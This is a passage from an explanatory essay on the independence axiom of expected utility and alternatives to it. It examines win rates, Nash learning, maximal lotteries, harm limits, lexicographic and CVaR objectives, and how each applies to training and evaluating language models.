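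The philosophers Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. Buchak rejects their arguments but concedes that they reveal some disadvantages of her theory. Briggs objects that people who follow it lose a valuable way to simplify decisions. Independence lets a developer comparing two models ignore every case in which both give the same reply. Under Buchak's theory, those cases can affect which model is better, so the developer has to consider them all.

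Some of the disagreement matters less when many gambles add up. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, a 2009 essay, Stuart Armstrong argues that even people who reject independence should use expected utility in most situations. If the gambles are independent and none is too variable, the average outcome matters most in the long run. For example, the developer who subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation valued a policy with a 0.5% chance of C at $98.79, below the $99 for the reliably vague one. Over 100 independent replies, the deduction shrinks from $0.71 to $0.07 per reply, so the developer values the policy that sometimes gives C at $99.43 per reply, above the vague one.

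Armstrong's argument helps less if one hidden weakness causes many failures at once, because the replies are then not independent. It also does not remove a limit on the share of unacceptable replies, since a model with a 3% chance of failing on each reply will still fail on about 3% of a million replies.

### When a lottery beats both of its outcomes

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of the axiom for society's preferences. Suppose Ann and Bob equally want the same banana. Society's total utility is the same whoever gets it, so under independence a coin toss is as good as giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

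Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the foundations of decision theory, makes a broader case for preferences like this. He takes each person's expected utility from a lottery and ranks lotteries by the geometric average. For two people, that is the square root of the product. In his example, Alice would rather move to Atlanta and Bob would rather move to Boston, but Bob may get a job in California. These utilities, chosen here for illustration, fit the story:

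| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The products are 0.08 for Atlanta and 0.10 for Boston, so the couple prefer Boston. A coin toss between the two gives Alice 0.5 and Bob 0.3, for a product of 0.15, which is higher than for either city. With an 80% chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.32 and Bob 0.82, for a product of 0.26. With Boston as the fallback, the product is 0.18. The couple now prefer Atlanta, which violates independence.

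If the job falls through, someone could offer to move the couple to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because Bob's interests had already counted for so much in the plan to go to California. This is resolute choice, with a better reason behind it than the developer's past risk, since what Bob might have had seems relevant to fairness. Commenters on his essay objected that Bob didn't get California and would still be happier in Boston. One added that both partners could do better by agreeing in advance that whoever got their way would compensate the other. Garrabrant said he was describing the couple's preferences in a case where compensation wasn't practical.

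Another commenter thought the outcomes were described too coarsely. "Atlanta after the job fell through" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" are different outcomes, and a single utility function can give them different values. The same reply works against Diamond. Ann getting the banana after a fair toss is different from Ann getting it because someone favoured her, so the toss leads to better outcomes and preferring it doesn't violate the axiom. This also explains why nobody needs to toss the coin again once Ann has won. A defender of Harsanyi could instead deny that the toss helps, since Bob has no banana either way.

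### How finely to describe an outcome

Redescribing the outcomes can also make Allais's choices consistent with independence. Elliott Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, points out that getting nothing may be worse for someone who was almost certain to win, because they feel more disappointed. "Nothing" then counts as two different outcomes. The author replies that this makes the axiom "unfalsifiable", because no pattern of choices violates independence if any feature of a gamble can become part of its outcomes.

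The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a similar principle. Under it, extra disappointment can make two outcomes different, but the fact alone that someone once had a better offer can't, because that is a sunk cost.

This restores the axiom's force, but people must now agree on what it is rational to care about before they can say whether someone has violated it, and they may not agree about fairness. Outcomes described in more detail can also appear in fewer gambles. For example, "nothing, after nearly winning a million" can't be a prize in a lottery that almost always pays nothing, yet the usual proofs assume that any outcomes can be mixed in any proportions.

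The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still rather keep the expected-utility rule and look for limits on the utility function. He notes that *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) calls it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way.

Under Broome's limit, a developer can count users' distrust or a regulator's fine as part of an outcome, because both have real effects. But the developer can't excuse every reversal by treating "a clear answer from a model under my limit" and "a clear answer from a model over my limit" as different outcomes. If users get the same help and nothing else changes, the developer would have to explain why the difference matters.

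### A developer who chooses once

Hammond and Gustafsson wrote about people who face a further choice after a draw, so applying their arguments to trained models is an inference. A developer usually fixes a model's probabilities before anyone asks it a question. When the model draws a reply, the developer cannot switch from B to A and so has no reason to pay anyone to prevent the switch. The usual objections to resolute choice also don't apply, because the developer cannot go back on the plan.

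That removes the money pump but not all of Gustafsson's case. He holds that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to break a rule of rationality in some possible situation, even one that never arises. A developer who accepts this has as much reason as anyone else to satisfy independence, but one who thinks preferences need to work only for choices that actually arise can reject his argument.

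Some developers will face the second stage anyway. Suppose a search tool breaks on 1.5% of requests, and any model gives a dangerous reply when it does. A developer who limits the risk of dangerous replies to 2% and must choose one model for every request picks B, because A would bring the total risk to 2.49%. Now suppose the system can check whether the tool worked before selecting a model, but can't prevent the dangerous reply if it didn't. When the tool works, A is within the limit and gives better answers, so the developer would want to use it, but that brings the total risk back to 2.49%. The developer has to decide whether the limit applies before or after the check, which would make no difference if their preferences satisfied independence.

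## Which training and evaluation methods do without the axiom?

A developer whose preferences violate independence, and who sees no reason to change them, can't rely on average reward. Researchers have proposed objectives that compare policies by win rate, limit how often a policy does harm, put safety ahead of quality, or judge a policy by its worst outputs. These methods give up different axioms, and most need information that ordinary comparisons between two outputs don't contain.

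### Counting wins

To measure one model's win rate against another, draw one output from each for the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. If the models are π and π′, the win rate is

W(π, π′) = Σ π(a) × π′(b) × P(a beats b)

where the sum covers every pair of outputs a and b, and a tie counts as half a win.

Mixing the same third output into both models can reverse the result. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. One policy gives A or C with equal probability, and another gives B or C with equal probability. Each of these four pairings comes up a quarter of the time:

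| First policy's output | Second policy's output | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 60% |
| A | C | 70% |
| C | B | 5% |
| C | C | 50% |

The average is 46.25%, so the first policy loses, although A beats B.

In general, let each policy give C with probability 1 − p. The win rate of the mixture with A is

W = p² P(A beats B) + p(1 − p) P(A beats C) + p(1 − p) P(C beats B) + ½(1 − p)²

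Subtracting ½ from both sides and collecting terms gives

W − ½ = p² [P(A beats B) − ½] + p(1 − p) [P(A beats C) − P(B beats C)]

The first term is positive because A beats B. The mixture with A can therefore lose only if B beats C more often than A does, and in that case it always loses once C is likely enough. In this example, it loses when the chance of C exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If every rater rejects C, as they might with dangerous medical advice, A and B both always beat it, so C narrows A's lead but can't reverse it.

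The reversal doesn't require any rater to violate independence. Suppose A explains the tides with jokes, B explains them plainly, and C is a rambling explanation. These raters would produce the win rates above:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55% |
| A, C, B | 5% |
| B, A, C | 10% |
| B, C, A | 30% |

If all of them obey independence and we ask which policy they would rather have, 60% will choose the mixture with A. If we instead show them one output from each policy, the mixture with A wins only 46.25% of the time, because the 30% who dislike the jokes choose even the rambling answer over A. Evaluators nearly always use the second procedure, which measures something different from the first.

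The Bradley-Terry formula can't produce these numbers. If A has a higher score than B, the formula implies that A beats any C more often than B does. Given the 60% and the 95%, it predicts that A will beat C about 97% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity, the weaker condition described earlier, also rules out the reversal.

But neither condition prevents reversals between policies that already mix outputs. In an earlier example, the formula gave the clear, vague and dangerous warfarin answers scores of 4, 3 and 0. With those scores, a policy that gives the clear answer 70% of the time and the dangerous one 30% of the time beats an always-vague policy in 52.6% of comparisons. If both policies are changed to give the dangerous answer half the time and follow the original policy the other half, the first policy's win rate falls to 47.8%. Its original win is at least as worrying as the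 reversal. A win counts the same whether the losing answer was slightly vague or could have killed someone, so a model that gives dangerous advice three times in ten can still beat one that never does.

### Bilinear utility

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory in which preferences like these can be perfectly orderly. Instead of giving each output a utility, it gives every pair a number φ(a, b), which is positive if a is better than b and changes sign if we swap them. To compare two lotteries L and M, average this number over the pairs they might produce:

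φ(L, M) = Σ L(a) × M(b) × φ(a, b)

Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility compares two lotteries, L and M, using a function of both, and L is better than M if the result is positive. Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that SSB utility generalises expected utility and requires neither independence nor transitivity.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ is additive, meaning that φ(A, C) = φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) for any three outputs. Win rates fit the theory if φ is the win rate minus ½, but this φ isn't additive. In the tides example, φ(A, B) is 0.1 and φ(B, C) is 0.45, but φ(A, C) is 0.2 rather than 0.55. Bradley-Terry win rates aren't additive either, because no output can win more than 100% of the time, which is why the formula protects comparisons between single outputs but not comparisons between policies.

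Transitivity can fail even for a single rater with a consistent ranking. Suppose someone ranks five replies, from best to worst, as excellent, clear, vague, useless and dangerous, and always picks the better of any two.

| Policy | What it gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | Clear 60%, dangerous 40% | Beats Y 60% of the time |
| Y | Always vague | Beats Z 60% of the time |
| Z | Excellent 40%, useless 60% | Beats X 64% of the time |

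Brandl and Brandt call this the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. They don't think it makes such a person exploitable. In a money pump, the person is offered only a few options at a time, but someone who could choose any mixture from the start would pick one that no other option beats and refuse to trade it. For X, Y and Z, that mixture uses X 29% of the time, Y 41% and Z 29%. However, it gives dangerous advice about 12% of the time, while always using Y would give none.

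Brandl and Brandt's case for the theory comes from voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no reasonable rule can always turn individual rankings into a transitive group ranking unless one person dictates the result. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the group choose lotteries, and they find that exactly one rule then satisfies Arrow's other conditions and treats everyone equally. Under this rule, the group prefers lottery L to lottery M if a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer a draw from L to a draw from M than the reverse, which amounts to comparing win rates. If everyone's preferences must instead satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, such a rule exists only when each person sorts outcomes into just two classes.

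This is a strong argument for counting wins when people disagree about matters of taste. But the theorem assumes that individuals also compare lotteries by which one is more likely to give the better outcome. Someone who prefers Y to X because X is dangerous doesn't compare them this way, and the rule gives the wrong answer for that person.

### Training two models against each other

Google DeepMind researchers turned win rates into a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. A neural network learns to predict how often people prefer one output to another, without giving either output a score of its own. The developer then looks for the policy π that achieves

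max over π of [min over π′ of W(π, π′)]

The policy π should do as well as possible against its hardest opponent. The solution wins at least half the time against every other policy.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this solution is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in the 1960s and Fishburn later studied. If one output beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always gives that output. Otherwise, it randomizes among several outputs.

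The paper also reports tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons between favourite colours. The reversal described earlier comes from one of these tests, in which two of five imaginary people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three ranked them blue, red, green. A majority preferred blue to each of the other colours, but red won more comparisons in total (7 to blue's 6), so the RLHF model switched to red once green was an option. A model trained by self-play, a form of Nash learning, almost always answered "blue" with or without green. When the imaginary people's preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on a single colour, while the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time.

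These tests show that the training finds the maximal lottery when there are three one-word answers and thousands of clean comparisons. They don't show that real users prefer the resulting model, and they didn't include any unacceptable answers.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a Nash-trained model mixes its answers exactly when no response beats all the others, and that, ties aside, it then uses at least three responses. They also estimate how likely this is if each person's ranking is partly random. With three raters, the chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. As that number grows, cycles become almost certain, and no reward model can represent a majority preference that contains a cycle. The assumption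 of partly random rankings suits poems better than the warfarin question, where nearly everyone would rank accurate advice above dangerous advice. These results concern transitivity between single responses, so they are not evidence about independence.

#### When groups of users disagree

Evaluators can use maximal lotteries to choose among existing models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result can be very sensitive to who votes. In its example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about the first two comparisons but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, which creates a cycle. If 51% of the voters speak English, the maximal lottery uses model 1 every time. If 49% do, it uses model 1 and model 3 about half the time each,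 with a 1% chance of model 2.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery over models, chosen to maximise its lowest win rate against any opponent in any group. In the example, the lottery uses model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 the rest, whatever the share of English speakers. It wins at least 40% of comparisons in each group, whereas model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

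Khalaf and colleagues then applied the method to votes from Arena, divided into English, Polish, Chinese and Russian prompts. The ordinary maximal lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. An earlier version of their paper gives the robust lottery's weights as 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30% for DeepSeek R1, 27% for an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Claude Opus 4. They tested the method on the 20% of votes they had set aside. Allowing for larger shifts between groups raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. It also reduced the gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and those set aside, from about 6% to 2%. This is better evidence than the colour tests because real users cast the votes. But it shows only that the lottery wins votes on pairs of outputs, since nobody asked those users whether they would accept being assigned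 a model at random.

Pairwise labels come closest to supplying the data these methods need. Nash learning needs a good estimate of the win rate for every pair of outputs. Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so the network has to infer these rates. Robust lotteries also require each rater's group, but the Arena data identified only the language of the prompt. To make a win over a dangerous answer count for more than a win over a vague one, the developer would also need to ask raters how much better the preferred output is.

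### A limit on harm

Another approach keeps the average reward and adds a limit:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[h(x, y)] ≤ δ

Here h measures harm. If h is 1 for an unacceptable output and 0 for any other, δ is the highest failure rate the developer will allow. This training objective is a form of the threshold rule, so it violates both independence and continuity.

For any one training run, though, the result is hard to distinguish from expected utility. The standard way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty λ on harm and maximise the Lagrangian:

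E[r(x, y)] − λ(E[h(x, y)] − δ)

To see why this works, plot each available policy as a point, with its failure rate on the horizontal axis and its average reward on the vertical axis. If the developer can mix any two policies, the points form a region with no dents. The best policy within the limit lies on the region's upper edge, and we can draw a straight line that touches the region there without crossing it. The slope of that line is λ. Every available policy lies on or below the line, so none has a higher value of reward minus λ times harm. (This assumes that at least one available policy is safely within the limit.)

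In the earlier example of a 2% limit on failures, the best choice was to use a policy with a quality of 0.95 and a 5% failure rate for 40% of replies, and one with a quality of 0.80 that never fails for the rest. The first policy has 0.15 more quality and a failure rate 0.05 higher, a ratio of 3. A developer who scored policies by subtracting 3 times the failure rate from the quality would give both policies, and every mixture of them, 0.80. The 40% mixture would tie for best, so an observer who saw only this decision could conclude that the developer maximises expected utility.

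The difference appears when the available policies change. Suppose the riskier policy's quality is 0.90 instead of 0.95:

| Quality of the riskier policy | Best choice with a 2% limit | Penalty that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Use it for 40% of replies | 3 |
| 0.90 | Use it for 40% of replies | 2 |

No single penalty fits both rows. With a penalty of 3, the developer would have stopped using the riskier policy when its quality fell to 0.90, and with a penalty of 2, they would have used it for every reply when its quality was 0.95.

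A shared fault has a similar effect. If a broken search tool makes 1.5% of replies dangerous under either policy, only half a percentage point of the limit remains. The developer can then use the riskier policy, with its quality of 0.95, for only about 10% of replies instead of 40%. A developer who applied a fixed penalty of 2.9 to dangerous replies would use the riskier policy for every reply, with or without the fault.

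The limit also links unrelated prompts. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that in a constrained problem, the best policy can depend on where the system is likely to start, while ordinary reinforcement learning always has a policy that is best from every starting point. For a chatbot, the starting point is the prompt. If harm on medical questions uses up most of the limit, the developer has to make the model more cautious about chemistry questions too. The best answer to one question could therefore depend on what else users ask.

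A developer can't learn from comparisons which outputs count as failures, so someone has to judge each output against a fixed standard. Checking that the failure rate is below the limit also takes many judgements. If a model produces no failures in n replies, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Checking a limit of 2% therefore takes about 150 replies with no failures, and checking a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

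Labeling errors matter more as the limit gets stricter. If a harm detector wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a model that fails once in a thousand replies will appear to fail about 11 times in a thousand. Training the model to meet a limit of one in 200 would then mostly teach it to avoid whatever confuses the detector.

### Safety before quality

A developer can also use the lexicographic rule as a training objective, which keeps independence and gives up continuity.

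Keeping independence has a practical benefit for systems that act in several steps. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic problem, unlike a constrained one, always has a policy that is best from every starting point and doesn't need to randomise. Their proof assumes a finite problem in which later steps count for less than earlier ones. The system can plan by keeping two numbers for each situation, one for safety and one for reward. If step e doesn't itself cause a disaster or end the task, and τ is everything that follows, the two numbers are

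u₁(e, τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e, τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) × r(e) + γ(e) × u₂(τ)

The first number, u₁, is the negative of the probability of a disaster, r(e) is the reward for the step, and γ(e) is the weight on later steps. If the probability of a later disaster is 10%, a step worth 10 points adds only 9.

In one example, a planning system must choose between going left and going right. From one square, going right earns more but is riskier, so the best policy goes left. From another, both directions are equally risky, and the best policy goes right for the reward.

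Language models rarely tie like this, and a developer can only estimate their risks. If two equally safe models each fail a few times in a test, which one looks safer will depend on chance, however much better the other one's answers are.

An obvious fix is to treat small differences in risk as ties, and Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm that allows this. But it can make preferences cyclic. Suppose three models have failure rates of 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.8%, the riskier ones give better answers, and the developer ignores differences of up to 0.5 percentage points. The second model then beats the first and the third beats the second on quality, but the first beats the third on safety. Measuring every model against the safest one available removes the cycle, but it turns the rule into a risk threshold that changes whenever a safer model becomes available.

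For a fixed list of models, a large enough penalty on failures gives the same choice as a lexicographic objective. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and any two models' failure rates differ by at least 0.001 percentage points, any penalty above 100,000 is large enough. The developer can therefore often train with ordinary methods, though penalties that large make training less stable.

Shakerinava and colleagues don't propose a training algorithm. They cite 2022 work in which Skalse and others proved that several lexicographic learning algorithms converge and reported good benchmark results, though neither finding is evidence about chatbots. Shakerinava and colleagues still say that lexicographic optimisation remains difficult.

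Lexicographic training needs the same labels for unacceptable outputs as a limit does. It also needs evidence that no improvement in quality would justify any extra risk, and comparisons between single outputs can't provide that evidence. The developer would have to say, for example, whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of dangerous advice in return for clearer answers to everyone else.

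### The worst outputs

A common way to judge a risky investment is to average its worst outcomes. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and at 100% it is the average of all outcomes.

Suppose the clear warfarin answer scores 1, the vague one 0.8 and the dangerous one −10.

| Policy | Average score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% clear, 1% dangerous | 0.89 | −1.2 |
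| Always vague | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First policy, with a 10% chance of the dangerous answer mixed in | −0.20 | −10 |
| Second policy, with the same chance mixed in | −0.28 | −10 |

For the first policy, the worst 5% of answers are the 1% that are dangerous and another 4% that are clear, so its CVaR is (0.01 × −10 + 0.04 × 1)/0.05 = −1.2. A developer who maximises CVaR prefers the reliably vague policy. Once both policies have an extra 10% chance of the dangerous answer, the worst 5% are all dangerous answers, and the developer no longer prefers either policy. A preference for always giving the clear answer over always giving the vague one would disappear in the same way. Once the chance of the dangerous answer exceeds 5%, the developer has no reason to improve any of the other replies.

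CVaR can also reverse a preference when the common outcome is good. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. One option is worth 0 for certain, so its CVaR is 0. The other is worth −1 or 2 with equal probability, so its CVaR is −1. If we mix each half-and-half with an outcome worth 2, the first option's CVaR is still 0. The second now gives −1 only a quarter of the time, so its CVaR rises to 0.5, which makes it better than the first.

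Training on CVaR turns out to be close to ordinary training, for much the same reason as with limits. We can write CVaR at level τ as

CVaR(π) = max over k of { k − E[max(k − score, 0)] / τ }

where k is a cutoff and only scores below it reduce the total. For the first policy in the table, the best cutoff is 1, which gives 1 − (0.01 × 11)/0.05 = −1.2, as before. If we fix k, every output has a fixed adjusted score, and the developer can maximise the average of those scores in the usual way. They can repeat this for several values of k and keep the best result. As with λ, the final policy maximises expected utility for some set of scores, but those scores depend on which policies were available.

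#### Which objectives allow planning

Tasks with many steps are harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each situation by assuming the system will act well afterwards. Ávila Pires and colleagues asked which other objectives dynamic programming can optimise if the system predicts the whole distribution of its total reward rather than just the average.

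They found that the objective must be "indifferent to mixtures", which means that if one plan is at least as good as another in every situation the system might face, it must still be at least as good when chance decides which situation arises. This is half of independence, because it rules out reversals but allows a preference to become indifference. Their example is an objective that accepts a policy only if its total reward is certain not to be negative, and treats all other policies as equally bad. This objective violates independence, but a system can still plan for it step by step if the task has a fixed maximum length.

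Their guarantees for tasks that may go on forever, with later rewards discounted, also require small changes in the distribution of rewards to have proportionately small effects on the objective. Only expected utility meets both conditions. Whether planning could work without the second condition is an open question.

CVaR fails the first condition, as the reversal above illustrates, so a system can't plan for it directly. It can plan for the version with a fixed cutoff if it keeps a running total of its rewards. If the cutoff is 0, for example, a system that has earned 5 points can risk losing 5 without penalty, but one that has earned nothing can't, so the best action depends on the total so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method, when it includes this total, can get as close as we like to the best possible CVaR.

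The experiments used small grid worlds and the video game Pong, in which a single trained system could aim for different final scores. They support the general approach, but they did not test CVaR on a language model or any outcome like dangerous advice.

A chatbot's developer would also have trouble measuring a policy's worst outputs, because they are by definition rare. If τ is 0.1%, only about one sampled reply in a thousand helps estimate how bad they are. The scores must also be comparable across prompts. Adding ten points to every reply to the warfarin question doesn't change which model has the best average, but it raises the dangerous answer from −10 to 0, which could take it out of the worst 5%. Asking raters what they would pay for the better of two outputs doesn't solve this, because the prices measure only the difference between the two. Raters would have to judge replies to different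 prompts on one absolute scale.

### The best of several outputs

Some developers instead care most about a system's best outputs. A system that searches for mathematical proofs can discard its failures, so one brilliant attempt and nine useless ones are better than ten mediocre ones. Ávila Pires and colleagues also define an optimistic CVaR, which averages the best outcomes instead of the worst, and show how to optimise it with the same running total.

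GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, apply a related idea to language models. Their method draws several outputs for each prompt and counts only the best, and it does this for many possible reward functions, because the developer isn't sure what the user wants:

E over reward functions R of E[max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ))]

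Suppose half of users want answer A and half want answer B, and the model draws two outputs. If it always gives A or always gives B, it satisfies half of the users. If it gives each answer half the time, a user has a 75% chance of getting the right answer at least once. The mixture is better than both policies it combines, which violates independence if we treat a policy as a lottery over single outputs. If users see two outputs and keep the better one, however, the outcome is the pair, and the developer is maximising expected utility.

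GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if several answers are equally likely to be the right one, the best policy for more than one draw gives them all equal probability. An ordinary bonus for randomness also spreads out the model's answers, but gives some probability to bad ones.

The method needs a distribution over reward functions. Developers can't get one from pooled labels unless they know which comparisons came from the same person or have some other way to represent disagreement. The method also counts only the best output, so a model that gives one excellent answer and one dangerous answer scores as well as a model that gives two excellent ones. It is therefore suitable only if something reliably removes the dangerous answer before anyone acts on it.
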